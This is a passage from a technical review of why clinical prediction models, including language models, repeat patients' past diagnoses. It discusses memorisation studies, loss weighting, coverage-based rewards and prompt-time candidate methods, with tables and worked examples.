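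The tendency to predict "healthy" is compatible with persistence bias because the models were given no earlier visits. A model could over-predict diseases already in the record and under-predict all others. But the result counts against attributing a false prediction of influenza to a general readiness to diagnose. Asking the same question with and without the disease in the patient's earlier record would show whether the record changes the answer.

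### Records absorbed in training

Memorisation bias is a shift in a model's predictions for a patient caused by having that patient's earlier records in its training data. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) measured it in four datasets. None of the models was a language model, and each assessed a patient's current record instead of forecasting the next visit.

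| Dataset | Records | Patients | Main type of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-ECG | 799,981 heart tracings | 161,332 | Vision transformer |
| MIMIC-CXR | 357,522 chest X-rays | 61,868 | DenseNet, an image network |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency visits | 201,213 | Random forest |
| HEEDB | 10,457,413 heart tracings | 1,802,104 | Vision transformer |

Knolle and colleagues divided the records of returning patients into earlier ones, which could be used for training, and later ones, used only for testing. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on the earlier records of a random half of the patients, so every patient was in the training data of 100 models and absent from that of the other 100. They then compared the two groups' predictions for that patient's later records. Both groups' training data included other patients at random, so the influence of those patients averaged out.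 As a check, the researchers also split the 200 models into two groups at random and found no significant difference between the groups' predictions for any record.

With the real division, predictions did change for some later records, mostly by small amounts but in a few cases by more than 70 percentage points. The effect faded with time, though in HEEDB it was still detectable in some tracings made more than 25 years after the patient's last training record.

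How often it occurred depended heavily on the type of model. Knolle and colleagues compared three types on the emergency department data, where the task was to predict hospital admission and critical outcomes, not diagnoses:

| Type of model | Later records affected | Training records affected | Largest change in a later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2.25% | 93.53% | 16.7 points |
| Neural network (ResNet) | 0.12% | 3.61% | 10.2 points |
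| Logistic regression | 0.04% | 0.77% | 1.2 points |

A random forest combines many decision trees, and logistic regression uses a weighted sum of the inputs. All three models predicted about equally well for patients outside the training data, with AUROCs between 0.825 and 0.834, so an ordinary accuracy test would not show which of them memorises patients.

Models trained on patients' earlier records were significantly less likely to detect a condition that was absent from those records when patients returned with it, but when patients returned unchanged, they were significantly better at detecting the conditions patients had and ruling out those they didn't. Knolle and colleagues chart the size of the change for each condition and describe the total number of extra missed diagnoses as modest.

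The researchers made these comparisons only on later records where they had already detected memorisation, so the loss of sensitivity doesn't apply to returning patients in general. If 1,000 patients return with a new condition, memorisation affects 2% of them, and sensitivity in that group falls by 10 points, the model would miss two more diagnoses. The researchers also chose where to divide each patient's records so that more new conditions would fall in the later part. Their study shows that memorisation can reduce sensitivity, but not how often this would happen in a hospital.

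Memorisation and persistence bias would both produce better results for unchanged patients and worse results for new conditions. But memorisation pulls a prediction towards whatever state the model saw in training, which is often good health. If a patient's heart tracings were normal in the training data and the patient returns with a heart attack, the model may underestimate the probability of a heart attack and so miss it without repeating any earlier diagnosis.

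Knolle and colleagues almost eliminated the effect with differential privacy, a training method that adds random noise to limit how much the model can learn from any one item. When they applied the limit to each record, some predictions still changed by more than 40 points under the weakest settings. When they applied it to each patient, they found at most two affected later records in MIMIC-ECG and none in HEEDB. This supports the view that the model was recognising the patient, since records of the same person resemble one another. The protection reduced accuracy, partly because the researchers kept only one training record per patient, which shrank the MIMIC-ECG training set from 475,512 records to 146,332.

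### A language model that had seen some of its test patients

In *MERLIN-DDx*, Frick, Fast and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on memorisation in language models. They trained versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters to read a note from the start of a hospital stay and predict the diagnosis codes for that stay. They split the training and test data by admission, not by patient, so 390 of the 2,184 test admissions belonged to patients who also had an admission in the training data.

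Frick and colleagues looked at codes for chronic conditions in these 390 admissions. The model found 66.8% of the codes that the same patient also had at a training admission, but only 24.7% of the rest. The researchers suggest that the model had memorised something about individual patients.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole 42-point gap. A chronic illness that doctors coded at two admissions is probably well established, and the new note is likely to mention it or the drugs that treat it. Even a model that had never seen the patient would probably find such illnesses more easily than the others. To isolate memorisation, researchers would have to train a second model without these patients and compare the two, as Knolle and colleagues did. The figures also count only correct predictions, so they don't show whether the model wrongly predicted old codes that didn't recur. The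 improvements on chronic conditions persisted when Frick and colleagues left out all 390 admissions, so most of the benefit of training came from elsewhere.

### Which patients each route can affect

Memorisation cannot explain why a model repeats diagnoses for patients whose records it never trained on. This probably applies to the prompted language models in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, which repeated diagnoses that were in the prompt. Some MIMIC records could have leaked into the models' general training text, but only approved researchers may use the full data.

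Memorisation is a more serious concern when a hospital trains a model on its own records and then uses it on the same patients. Each returning patient's history then appears in both the training data and the prompt. A test that splits the data by admission rather than by patient would make such a model look better than it is, because most returning patients have the same chronic illnesses as before.

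History in the prompt can affect a model's estimate for any patient, and Zeng and Zhang's experiment shows that an earlier judgement can move that estimate a long way. None of these studies tested a past diagnosis in the same way. A researcher could take records that mention influenza from three years ago and ask the model for the probability of influenza at the next visit, with and without that entry. Suppose the model gives 40% with the entry and 2% without it, while the true rates for patients with and without that history are 3% and 2%. The entry would then have caused a large over-prediction, which is persistence bias in the strict sense.

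## Experiments that change how models are trained

If models repeat old diagnoses because of how they are trained, changing the training should reduce the repetition. A team at New York University tested this in *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale* in 2025, and then on a larger set of diseases with RAVEN, which Gao and colleagues described in 2026. The models in both studies were trained on the same patient records, with a loss that gives an event less weight the more often it has already appeared.

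### How the weighting works

The models read a patient's visits in order as a series of codes for diagnoses, medicines, laboratory results and personal details such as age. A separator marks the end of each visit and carries the time of the next one. At that separator, the model estimates how likely each of the 42,337 codes in its vocabulary is to appear at the next visit. These probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so diabetes and heart failure can both get 90%. To forecast further ahead, the researchers add a separator dated two or five years later and combine the scores for all the codes that define a disease.

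For each code, the ordinary loss is −log p if the code appears at the next visit and −log(1 − p) if it doesn't. The New York team multiplies the first of these by a weight:

w = max(λᶜ, w_min)

Here c is the number of times the code appears in the patient's history, and λ is a decay factor between 0 and 1. The floor, w_min, keeps the weight from approaching zero, but neither paper gives its value. Codes that don't appear at the next visit always have a weight of 1.

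The weighting also changes which prediction gives the lowest loss. If a code's true probability is q, its average loss is −wq log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest when

p/(1 − p) = w × q/(1 − q)

The weight therefore multiplies the odds. The table shows the effect at λ = 0.5, assuming that the floor is too low to matter.

| Earlier appearances | Weight | Best prediction if the true probability is 90% |
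|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 82% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 53% |

A model that minimised this loss perfectly would predict too few repeats, which is the opposite of persistence bias. It would also lower its predictions most for the diagnoses that recur most often. In the earlier example, influenza returned in 3% of patients and diabetes in 90%. If influenza has appeared once and diabetes three times, the prediction that minimises the loss falls from 3% to 1.5% for influenza and from 90% to 53% for diabetes. The weight depends only on the count, so a passing illness and a permanent one get the same weight if they have appeared equally often.

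For a code that is new to the patient, the weight is 1, so the best prediction doesn't change. Any improvement in predicting new diseases has to come indirectly, for example because a model of limited size uses less of its capacity on repeats. The count also applies to each code separately, so a slightly different code for the same heart failure gets full weight as a new event.

### Earlier alerts

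The 2025 paper varied the decay factor for dementia and pancreatic cancer. Stronger weighting lowered overall precision and recall but raised the on-time rate, which is the share of correctly flagged patients whom the model flags by their first diagnosis. Gao and colleagues found the same trade-off with RAVEN. Lowering λ from 1.0 (no weighting) to 0.25 nearly doubled the on-time rate for heart attacks and raised it by similar amounts for knee osteoarthritis, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) tended to fall when the test included repeated diagnoses.

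AUPRC would fall because the formula can rank patients in the wrong order. Suppose one patient has had a diagnosis once and has a 60% chance of having it again, while another has had it five times and has a 95% chance. At λ = 0.5, the best predictions are 43% for the first patient and 37% for the second.

The higher on-time rate is harder to interpret because it depends on the threshold for raising an alert. For each disease, the researchers choose the threshold that gives the best F1 score on a separate group of patients. Suppose patients with three earlier diagnoses have a 90% chance of another, and a woman who has never had the disease has a 15% chance. Without weighting, a threshold of 50% would catch the recurrences, but the model would flag the woman only after her diagnosis. At λ = 0.25, the prediction for the patients with three earlier diagnoses drops to 12%. A threshold low enough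 to catch them would also flag the woman before her diagnosis, even though her score is still 15%.

If the rate is a share of all correctly flagged patients, it can also rise without new early alerts when the weighting stops the model from flagging some patients after their diagnosis.

### Little change in ranking

AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it better shows whether the weighting helps a model tell who will develop a disease. An AUROC of 0.780 means that the model gives a higher risk to the patient who develops the disease in 780 of every 1,000 pairs of one patient who does and one who doesn't. The table shows averages of Gao and colleagues' results for the first onset of seven diseases, with and without pancreatic cancer included.

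| Decay factor λ | Two years, all seven | Two years, without pancreatic cancer | Five years, all seven | Five years, without pancreatic cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no weighting) | 0.772 | 0.785 | 0.751 | 0.765 |
| 0.75 | 0.774 | 0.786 | 0.753 | 0.762 |
| 0.5 | 0.780 | 0.794 | 0.752 | 0.770 |
| 0.25 | 0.775 | 0.792 | 0.748 | 0.769 |

Gao and colleagues chose λ = 0.5 for their main results. At that setting, the weighting correctly orders 8 more pairs per 1,000 at two years and 1 more at five years. Pancreatic cancer makes these averages noisy because only 39 patients in the five-year test developed it. Excluding pancreatic cancer raises the gains to about 10 pairs per 1,000 at two years and 5 at five years.

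Even these small gains may partly be chance. Gao and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling the test patients, which doesn't account for variation between training runs. That variation may be as large as the effect of the weighting. With λ fixed at 0.5, a model trained on half the patients had a lower two-year average (0.764) than one trained on a quarter (0.771). The clearest improvement is for knee osteoarthritis, where AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.726 at two years and from 0.674 to 0.697 at five. For heart failure, AUROC hardly changed at two years and fell slightly at five.

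The average also includes easy comparisons that no weighting could improve much. The two-year AUROC for prostate cancer is about 0.91 at every setting, largely because half the population can't get the disease. Among men in their sixties, it is only 0.592.

The two-year results for heart attacks suggest that the weighting mostly makes the model raise more alerts. The weighted model found 19.4% of the cases, compared with 14.3% for the unweighted one, but its precision was 4.6% instead of 5.0%. With 2,270 positive cases in the test, these figures imply about 6,500 alerts from the unweighted model and 9,600 from the weighted one. Lowering the unweighted model's threshold would also have found more cases. Ranking improved somewhat, with AUROC rising from 0.775 to 0.793, but AUPRC, which depends more on the highest-risk patients, went from 0.032 to 0.031.

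A fairer comparison would give both models the same number of alerts. Gao and colleagues calculated the result of a fixed number of alerts only for the weighted model, which would catch 25% of the heart attacks in the two-year test if it flagged the 5% of cases with the highest scores. The same calculation for the unweighted model would show how much of the gain remains.

RAVEN's raw scores also need adjustment before a hospital could use them as probabilities. On average, they were less accurate than giving every patient the disease's overall frequency as their risk. Gao and colleagues fitted a simple correction on other patients, which fixed most of this problem without changing how the scores ranked patients. For every disease, the scores also fell at some point in more than half of the cases as the time span grew from one year to five, even though a patient's risk of developing a disease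 within five years can't be lower than the risk within four.

### Is next-token training to blame?

Gao and colleagues compared RAVEN with several models, which gives some evidence on whether next-token training makes models worse at predicting new diseases. Three of the other models learned from the same patient records by predicting one code at a time. Multiclass predicts the next code in a fixed order. SeqLoss can predict any code that remains in the visit, so the order of the codes doesn't matter. EGE also predicts the time between visits.

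| Model | Training task | How it estimates risk | AUROC, two years | AUROC, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEN, λ = 0.5 | Whole next visit, with weighting | One step | 0.780 | 0.752 |
| RAVEN, λ = 1.0 | Whole next visit, no weighting | One step | 0.772 | 0.751 |
| BERT | Hidden codes, then each disease separately | One step | 0.767 | 0.757 |
| SeqLoss | Any remaining code in the visit | 64 simulated futures | 0.662 | 0.659 |
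| Multiclass | Next code in a fixed order | 64 simulated futures | 0.642 | 0.638 |
| EGE | Time gap, then next code | 64 simulated futures | 0.626 | 0.639 |
| MedGemma-27B | General and medical text | Average of 50 stated probabilities | 0.659 | 0.638 |

At two years, RAVEN leads the best next-token record model by 0.118. Without the weighting, RAVEN still leads by 0.110, so the weighting accounts for little of the difference. Removing the arbitrary order of codes within a visit doesn't explain much either, since SeqLoss is only 0.020 above Multiclass. BERT, which used neither next-token training nor the weighting, does about as well as RAVEN.

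This pattern fits the idea that next-token training is worse for predicting new diseases, but every next-token record model in the table also estimates risk by simulation. With 64 simulated futures, the smallest nonzero risk a model can give is 1 in 64, or 1.6%. Suppose some patients have a 0.5% risk of a cancer and the rest have a 0.05% risk. A model that output these exact risks would separate the two groups perfectly. If the same model estimated risk from 64 simulations, it would usually give patients in both groups a risk of zero, and its AUROC for separating them would be about 0.62. This may be why all three simulation models scored about 0.50 on pancreatic cancer at two years, which is no better than guessing.

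The five-year results for individual diseases also suggest that simulation does badly on the rarer ones. For knee osteoarthritis, the most common of the seven, SeqLoss (0.671) nearly matches the unweighted next-visit model (0.674). For COPD, the second most common, the gap is 0.036. For the other five, the best simulation model trails the unweighted one by 0.077 to 0.147.

However, a shortage of simulations can't be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues increased the number to 256 for five diseases at the five-year horizon, but most of the improvement came within the first 64, and none of the simulation models matched RAVEN on any of the five. An error early in a simulated future also affects everything that follows, and running more simulations doesn't fix that.

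*Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) tested SCOPE and REACH, two other ways to estimate risk from the same kind of model, on 11 outcomes in two health systems. They matched the accuracy of 100 ordinary simulations with a median of 2.5 to 3.4 times fewer generated tokens, and over 80 times fewer for the rarest outcomes. Ordinary simulation is therefore especially inefficient for rare new diseases, however well the model has learned to predict them.

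MedGemma's results also suggest that the method of prediction matters. It wasn't trained on the New York records, but it scored 0.748 for heart attacks at two years, compared with 0.604 for the best next-token model that was. Gao and colleagues asked it to state a probability, which had worked better in preliminary tests on prostate cancer than having it write out a future history and checking that for the disease. MedGemma still scored below RAVEN on all seven diseases, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from next-token training and how much from its lack of training on patient records.

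The 2025 paper had worse results with another prompted model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The model had to list the diagnosis codes a patient would receive over the next five years. For dementia, precision and recall were both 1.8%. In Gao and colleagues' later version of the test, about 3% of cases were positive, so random alerts would have had higher precision. Vague instructions can't explain the failure, because the model was explicitly asked for "bold and confident predictions about new diagnoses". But it had to produce exact codes and saw long records only as summaries, so the test may be a poor measure of its ability to assess risk.

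Jing, Jeanselme and colleagues (2026), in *One Loss to Rule Them All*, better isolated the effect of the training objective. They compared next-token training with their own objective, ORA, while keeping the model design and record encoding the same. They then froze each model and trained a simple linear classifier on its internal representations, so that all the models made predictions in the same way. The tests used MIMIC-IV and the records of 6.7 million patients at Columbia University's medical centre. On average, ORA did better than next-token training across tasks that included predicting the first onset of coeliac disease and fatty liver disease.

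At each event in a record, ORA predicts when every code will next appear and, if the code is a measurement, its value. This gives new diagnoses far more influence on training than they have in next-token training. Suppose a record has 100 events and the last one is a first diagnosis of heart failure. Next-token training uses that diagnosis as a target once, while ORA uses it at each of the 99 earlier events, as often as it would use a code that had recurred throughout the record. This may partly explain ORA's advantage, but ORA also learns from timing and measurements, which next-token training handles less directly. Jing and colleagues didn't measure how often either model repeats old diagnoses, so their results support the case against next-token training for predicting disease in general, but don't show that it causes persistence bias.

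### A different hospital

The evidence for weighting is weaker on EHRSHOT, a set of Stanford records on which Gao and colleagues tested RAVEN without further training. The unweighted model had the highest AUROC on four of six conditions: lupus, high cholesterol, high blood pressure and coeliac disease. Weighting raised AUROC for heart attacks and for pancreatic cancer, where it rose from 0.753 without weighting to 0.784 at λ = 0.5.

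Most of these results are too uncertain to show that weighting is harmful. For high blood pressure, the difference between no weighting and λ = 0.5 was 0.003. The difference for coeliac disease was much larger (0.672 against 0.572), but the range of uncertainty for the higher figure is 0.523 to 0.777. Only 21 patients in the coeliac test developed the disease, and only 20 in the lupus test did. RAVEN could also use only about a quarter of the rows in the Stanford data, mainly because its vocabulary has no codes for vital signs such as blood pressure.

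Heart attack is the only condition for which λ = 0.5 outperformed no weighting at both hospitals and over every time span tested. Results for the other conditions can be unstable. For pancreatic cancer, the strongest weighting gave the best result at Stanford but lowered the five-year AUROC in New York by 0.046. Both tests also used models trained in New York, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a proper replication would train the model from scratch on another hospital's records.

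### Rewarding a wider range of answers

Developers can also change how a language model is trained after it has learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to the same question, software scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* applied reinforcement learning to a small, 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 in a system called CARing. For each patient, the model writes 16 chains of reasoning, each ending in one diagnosis for the next visit.

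With an ordinary reward, each correct answer earns 1 point. A model that answers "hypertension" 16 times therefore earns as much as one that gives 16 different correct diagnoses. CARing divides the point by the number of answers that give the same diagnosis:

reward = 1/c if the diagnosis is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

Here c is the number of times a diagnosis appears among the 16 answers, whereas in RAVEN's formula it is the number of times the diagnosis appears in the patient's history. Suppose eight answers are hypertension, four are diabetes and one is heart failure, all correct, and the other three are wrong. Each hypertension answer earns 1/8, each diabetes answer 1/4, and the heart failure answer 1. The total is 3, the number of different correct diagnoses.

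Training then compares each reward with the group's average, which here is 3/16, or about 0.19. The rewards for diabetes and heart failure are above average, so the model becomes more likely to give those answers. The reward for hypertension is below average, so the model becomes less likely to give that answer even though it is correct.

The paper tested the effect of each training stage on MIMIC-III. Weighted F1 is a weighted average of the F1 scores for individual diagnoses.

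| Training | Weighted F1 | Recall@30 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.57 | 39.47 |
| Ordinary reward | 18.88 | 34.67 |
| Coverage reward | 25.41 | 40.27 |
| Coverage reward plus direct training on true diagnoses | 27.58 | 46.04 |

Training with the ordinary reward made the model worse. After 100 training steps, its 16 answers contained an average of 1.52 different correct diagnoses, compared with 2.89 under the coverage reward. Training that rewards only correctness can narrow a model's answers to a few safe ones. In a patient with chronic illnesses, the safest answers are often diagnoses already in the record, so such training could cause some of the repetition that Zhang and colleagues attribute to next-token prediction. The paper didn't check whether the answers that became more common were already in the record.

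The largest gain in recall came from the last stage, which trains the model directly on the patient's true diagnoses, including those that none of its answers contained. This may matter most for new diagnoses. If the model predicts heart failure only 1% of the time, there is an 85% chance that none of its 16 answers will mention it, and the coverage reward then has no heart failure prediction to reinforce.

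However, the paper reports no separate scores for novel and repeated diagnoses, and a model can give a wider range of answers without predicting anything new. In the earlier example, a patient had twelve past diagnoses with a 30% to 80% chance of returning and a hundred possible new ones with a 5% chance each. The 16 different answers with the highest expected coverage reward would be all twelve past diagnoses and only four new ones.

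CARing's training examples may encourage persistence bias. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the reasoning that the small model learned to imitate. DeepSeek was instructed to consider diagnoses that persist or recur, and to name only diagnoses already in the patient's history. In the paper's worked example, the patient had a brain aneurysm at the first of two visits. DeepSeek reasoned that it might still be relevant, and the correct answer was the same aneurysm. When the correct answer was a new disease, DeepSeek could not name it under these instructions. The training examples therefore included explicit arguments for old diagnoses, but the small model had to learn to predict new ones without any.

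## Experiments that add candidates, evidence or reasoning at prediction time

A hospital that uses a commercial language model usually can't retrain it, but it can change the prompts it sends. Zhang and colleagues designed EviCare to work this way. EviCare leaves the language model, normally Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, unchanged and uses a separate model trained on patient records to help prepare the prompt.

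### How EviCare builds a prompt

EviCare starts with a model trained on patient records, either BoxLM or RETAIN, which reads the patient's coded history and scores every diagnosis category for the next visit. EviCare keeps the highest-scoring categories as candidates. Results on MIMIC-III were best with 50 candidates. Zhang and colleagues suggest that shorter lists leave out true diagnoses and longer ones add noise.

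EviCare then ranks the patient's past diagnoses. The paper describes the ranking as based on each diagnosis's contribution to the record-trained model's prediction, but the formula uses the model's score for the same diagnosis at the next visit. Diagnoses with the highest scores for returning come first, so a patient's diabetes should appear above an old case of influenza. This step bears more directly on persistence bias than any other in EviCare, but the prompt gives only the order, without stating that the last diagnoses on the list are unlikely to return.

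EviCare next links each new candidate c to one of the patient's past diagnoses. For every pair of categories, Zhang and colleagues count the training patients who have had both. The link goes to the past diagnosis h with the largest count, G(h, c).

Suppose a patient has had hypertension and epilepsy, and mood disorders are a new candidate. There are eight training patients:

| Training patient | Hypertension | Epilepsy | Mood disorder |
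|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no |
| 5 | yes | no | no |
| 6 | yes | no | no |
| 7 | no | no | yes |
| 8 | no | no | no |

Three patients have both hypertension and a mood disorder, and two have both epilepsy and a mood disorder. EviCare would therefore add "Hypertension ⇒ Mood disorders" to the prompt.

Epilepsy would have been the better choice, because both patients with epilepsy have a mood disorder. Half of the patients with hypertension have one, but so do half of all eight patients, so hypertension gives no information about mood disorders here. It was chosen only because it is common. The counts also don't record the order of diagnoses, so a mood disorder that came years before the hypertension would still count towards the link.

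Qu and Färber avoid the first problem in Risk Horizons by using pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two items occur together with how often they would by chance:

PMI = log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

In the example, this is log(0.375 / (0.75 × 0.5)) = 0 for hypertension and log(0.25 / (0.25 × 0.5)) = 0.69 for epilepsy. Qu and Färber also account for which item came first. They still describe the links as "associational, not causal", because the same pattern can have different causes. Epilepsy might lead to a mood disorder, a drug for epilepsy might cause one, or a brain injury might cause both.

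Finally, EviCare combines everything in a prompt and has the language model rank the candidates. When predicting all diagnoses, it includes every earlier visit and both old and new candidates in the prompt. For novel diagnoses alone, it uses the separate prompt described earlier, which leaves out old diagnoses. Its novel and overall scores therefore come from different lists.

### What each addition contributes

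Zhang and colleagues added the components one at a time on MIMIC-III, with BoxLM as the record-trained model. The table gives precision as a percentage.

| Prompt | Novel, top 5 | Novel, top 10 | All diagnoses, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 alone | 0.65 | 2.76 | 47.03 |
| With candidates | 9.61 | 12.11 | 50.81 |
| With candidates and ranked history | 10.71 | 14.34 | 52.61 |
| With candidates, ranked history and links | 21.54 | 24.41 | 51.73 |

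The candidates raise novel precision@10 from 2.76 to 12.11. They prevent the language model from listing old diagnoses and give it the exact category names and the illnesses BoxLM predicts as likely. Any of these changes could raise the score without improving the language model's medical reasoning.

Random choices from such a list might do as well as Qwen3 with candidates, which found 11.04% of novel diagnoses. Suppose 40 new candidates remain after EviCare removes the old ones, and they include 44% of the patient's novel diagnoses. Ten random picks would then find a quarter of those, or 11% of the total. The paper doesn't report what share of novel diagnoses the candidate lists contain, so this comparison is only an illustration.

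BoxLM scored 16.51 on novel precision@10 without a language model. Qwen3 scored lower when it chose from BoxLM's candidates, with or without the ranked history, so its reordering made the predictions worse. A hospital would have done better to delete the old diagnoses from BoxLM's list and keep the rest in order, because deleting old diagnoses can only move new ones up.

That simple rule might even match the full system. BoxLM's top ten predictions found 15.31% of novel diagnoses, with places six to ten adding about 1.8 percentage points each. If the next places added as much, replacing four old diagnoses with new candidates would bring BoxLM to about 22%, the same as EviCare. The top ten probably contained enough old diagnoses to replace. Based on the dataset averages, roughly three were old diagnoses that did return, and others may have been old diagnoses that didn't. This estimate is rough,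 but it shows why EviCare needs to be compared with a filtered BoxLM list. The comparison is even more necessary on MIMIC-IV, where EviCare's novel precision@10 was only 16.88, against 15.08 for unfiltered BoxLM.

Zhang and colleagues also argue mathematically that the candidate list reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis, but this wouldn't be true for an ideal reasoner. BoxLM computes the list from the patient's record, so someone who had the record and knew how illnesses follow one another would learn nothing more from the list. The list can help Qwen3 because Qwen3 lacks some of that knowledge or doesn't use the record well.

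The links produce the largest gain, from 14.34 to 24.41. This is surprising because the links alone don't separate strong candidates from weak ones. The method gives every new candidate a link, however weak, and the printed example shows no counts. The links may prompt Qwen3 to use medical knowledge that it otherwise wouldn't. They may also repeat the candidates in a helpful order, or bring in data that BoxLM wasn't trained on. BoxLM learned from only 5% of the training data in these tests, and Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether the counts came from the same 5%.

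Researchers could test these explanations by keeping the candidates in the same order and linking each one to a random past diagnosis. If the score stayed near 24, the gain would not come from the content of the links.

The improvement doesn't depend on one language model. When Llama 3.1 replaced Qwen3, novel precision@10 was 22.15 with BoxLM and 20.73 with RETAIN, compared with 2.22 for Llama alone.

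### A correct prediction with a doubtful explanation

A language model can explain its predictions, which is one reason to use it instead of a filtered list. In the case study described earlier, Qwen3 on its own missed anaemia, high blood pressure and coronary disease. EviCare predicted all three, along with the two repeated diagnoses that Qwen3 found.

It attributed the high blood pressure to inflammation from the patient's acute pancreatitis. But the category was essential hypertension, which means high blood pressure with no single identifiable cause, so the explanation contradicts the diagnosis. High blood pressure is also so common among hospital patients that it would have been a good guess without any link to pancreatitis.

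A co-occurrence link makes this sort of error more likely because it joins two diagnoses with an arrow but gives no reason, so the language model has to supply one. Zhang and colleagues regard the explanations as clinically grounded, but they support this with examples rather than doctors' ratings. A doctor who checked only whether the prediction came true would have no reason to doubt this explanation.

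### Asking the model to reason first

Zhang and colleagues compared EviCare with two general reasoning methods for language models. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Self-consistency has it produce several such answers and keeps the conclusions that appear most often. Novel precision@10 was 24.58 for EviCare, 3.17 for chain-of-thought and 4.16 for self-consistency (4.26 in a second table).

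According to the paper, all three methods used the same candidate categories. If these were BoxLM's candidates, the low scores are hard to explain. Qwen3 scored 12.11 with those candidates and no special reasoning, so writing out its reasoning would have lowered its score by about three-quarters.

The scores would also be worse than chance. BoxLM's top ten predictions already contained 15% of novel diagnoses, and its top 50 must have contained more. If the 40 new candidates included even 30% of the novel diagnoses, ten random picks would find 7.5% on average, compared with the 3.07% found with chain-of-thought.

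More likely, "the same candidate CCS set" means the full set of 285 categories. Both results are close to the 3.7% calculated earlier for random guessing among new categories. The reasoning versions may also have given short answers, or names that the scoring program didn't recognise. Either way, the comparison shows that reasoning added little to plain Qwen3, but it doesn't show whether reasoning would help a model that has a good candidate list.

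Self-consistency also has a drawback for this task, because the vote removes much of the variety that sampling produces. Suppose a model mentions hypertension, which is in the record, in nine of ten answers, and a different new disease in each of several answers. Keeping the most frequent conclusions would retain hypertension and drop the new diseases.

In a more recent test of reasoning, *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* compared DeepSeek-V4-Flash's thinking and non-thinking modes, without training the model on the patient records. Thinking raised recall@10 for all diagnoses from 25.92% to 27.26% on MIMIC-III and from 27.81% to 29.67% on a sample of MIMIC-IV. But weighted F1 hardly changed on MIMIC-III and fell from 30.22 to 27.16 on the MIMIC-IV sample.

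In thinking mode, DeepSeek had higher recall@10 than all seven record-trained models on both datasets, but the best record-trained model had higher recall@40 on both. DeepSeek may have ranked continuing illnesses well but had trouble naming new ones, or it may have given fewer than 40 answers. Separate scores for repeated and novel diagnoses would help distinguish these explanations.

### Reranking in Risk Horizons

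The language model did improve the ranking in Risk Horizons. Qu and Färber gave it the patient's latest visit and about 100 candidate diagnoses, and told it to choose only from that list. They then combined its ranking with the system's original scores:

final score = λ × language model score + (1 − λ) × original score

Here λ, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets how much weight the language model gets. With Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), recall@10 on diagnoses rose from 0.195 to 0.306. With Llama 3.1 (8 billion), it rose only to 0.213, and the results varied so much between runs that this may not be a real gain. EviCare's results all come from models of the smaller size.

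Qu and Färber report separate figures for repeated and new diagnoses only for the version without a language model, so their results don't show how much of this improvement came from each. About 28% of next-visit diagnoses were repeats, so a list containing every repeat but no new diagnoses would have a recall of about 0.28. A score of 0.306 therefore probably includes some new diagnoses. But the original system also found some, so most of the improvement could have come from ranking old diagnoses better.

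Results depended heavily on the quality of the candidates. The same 70-billion-parameter model reached only 0.196 when it chose from the 80 most common diagnoses. When Risk Horizons used ordinary instead of hyperbolic geometry, its candidates were poor, and reranking by the smaller Llama raised recall on diagnoses only from 0.073 to 0.081. Without links between items in the record, average recall across diagnoses, procedures and medicines fell from 0.357 to 0.005 before any reranking.

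A fixed candidate list also limits what the language model can find. In MIMIC-IV, the candidate lists included 57.8% of the procedures that patients had, so even a perfect reranker would have missed the other 42%. Qu and Färber acknowledge that very new events, or changes in how a hospital codes them, can fall outside the list. This is a particular problem for a system meant to overcome persistence bias, because doctors most need help with the new diagnoses that the first model overlooks. Allowing the language model to add a few diagnoses of its own would remove the limit, but it could bring back old diagnoses and unsupported guesses.

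Reranking also increased the average time per prediction, from 0.3 to 6.8 seconds with the larger Llama. That may be acceptable before a planned appointment, but the extra time would add up for a hospital that screened every patient each night.

### Shortening the history

If old diagnoses lead a model to repeat them, showing it less of the record might help. In *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a test of decisions based on patients' records, language models were less accurate on cases with longer histories, and their explanations made less use of the relevant evidence. This is consistent with the idea, but the longer histories belonged to different patients, whose cases may have been harder.

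Shortening the same patients' records, however, can make predictions worse. *TrajOnco* (2026), which uses several language model agents to detect cancer early, varied how much recent history the system received. Its AUROC for lung cancer was 0.614 with about six months of records and 0.789 with an average of 5.7 years.

*Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025) suggests that the best length depends on the task. Its language models convert each record into a set of numbers for a separate classifier, so the results may not carry over to prompting. The table shows scores for one of them, a version of Qwen.

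| History included | New diagnoses | Operational outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.744 | 0.772 |
| One year | 0.724 | 0.781 |
| One month | 0.715 | 0.810 |
| One day | 0.720 | 0.817 |
| One hour | 0.599 | 0.771 |

A short history helped with predicting operational outcomes, but the full record was best for predicting new diagnoses. The differences in new-diagnosis scores between the full record and one day of history were small compared with the uncertainty in those scores. Still, these results don't suggest that cutting the history helps a model find new disease.

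For conditions already under way, recent visits may be enough for prediction. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) withheld parts of patients' histories from a language model and tested seven outcomes. The latest visit alone gave better predictions than the earliest visit alone for all seven outcomes, and the two latest visits matched or beat the full laboratory history for five.

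In the same study, the model had an average AUROC of 0.79 when given only the past laboratory values and diagnosis codes that define an outcome, and 0.67 when given everything else. An instruction to ignore past diagnoses could therefore remove some of the best evidence in the record. The other information became valuable when a patient had little recorded history of the outcome, as is also the case before a first onset.

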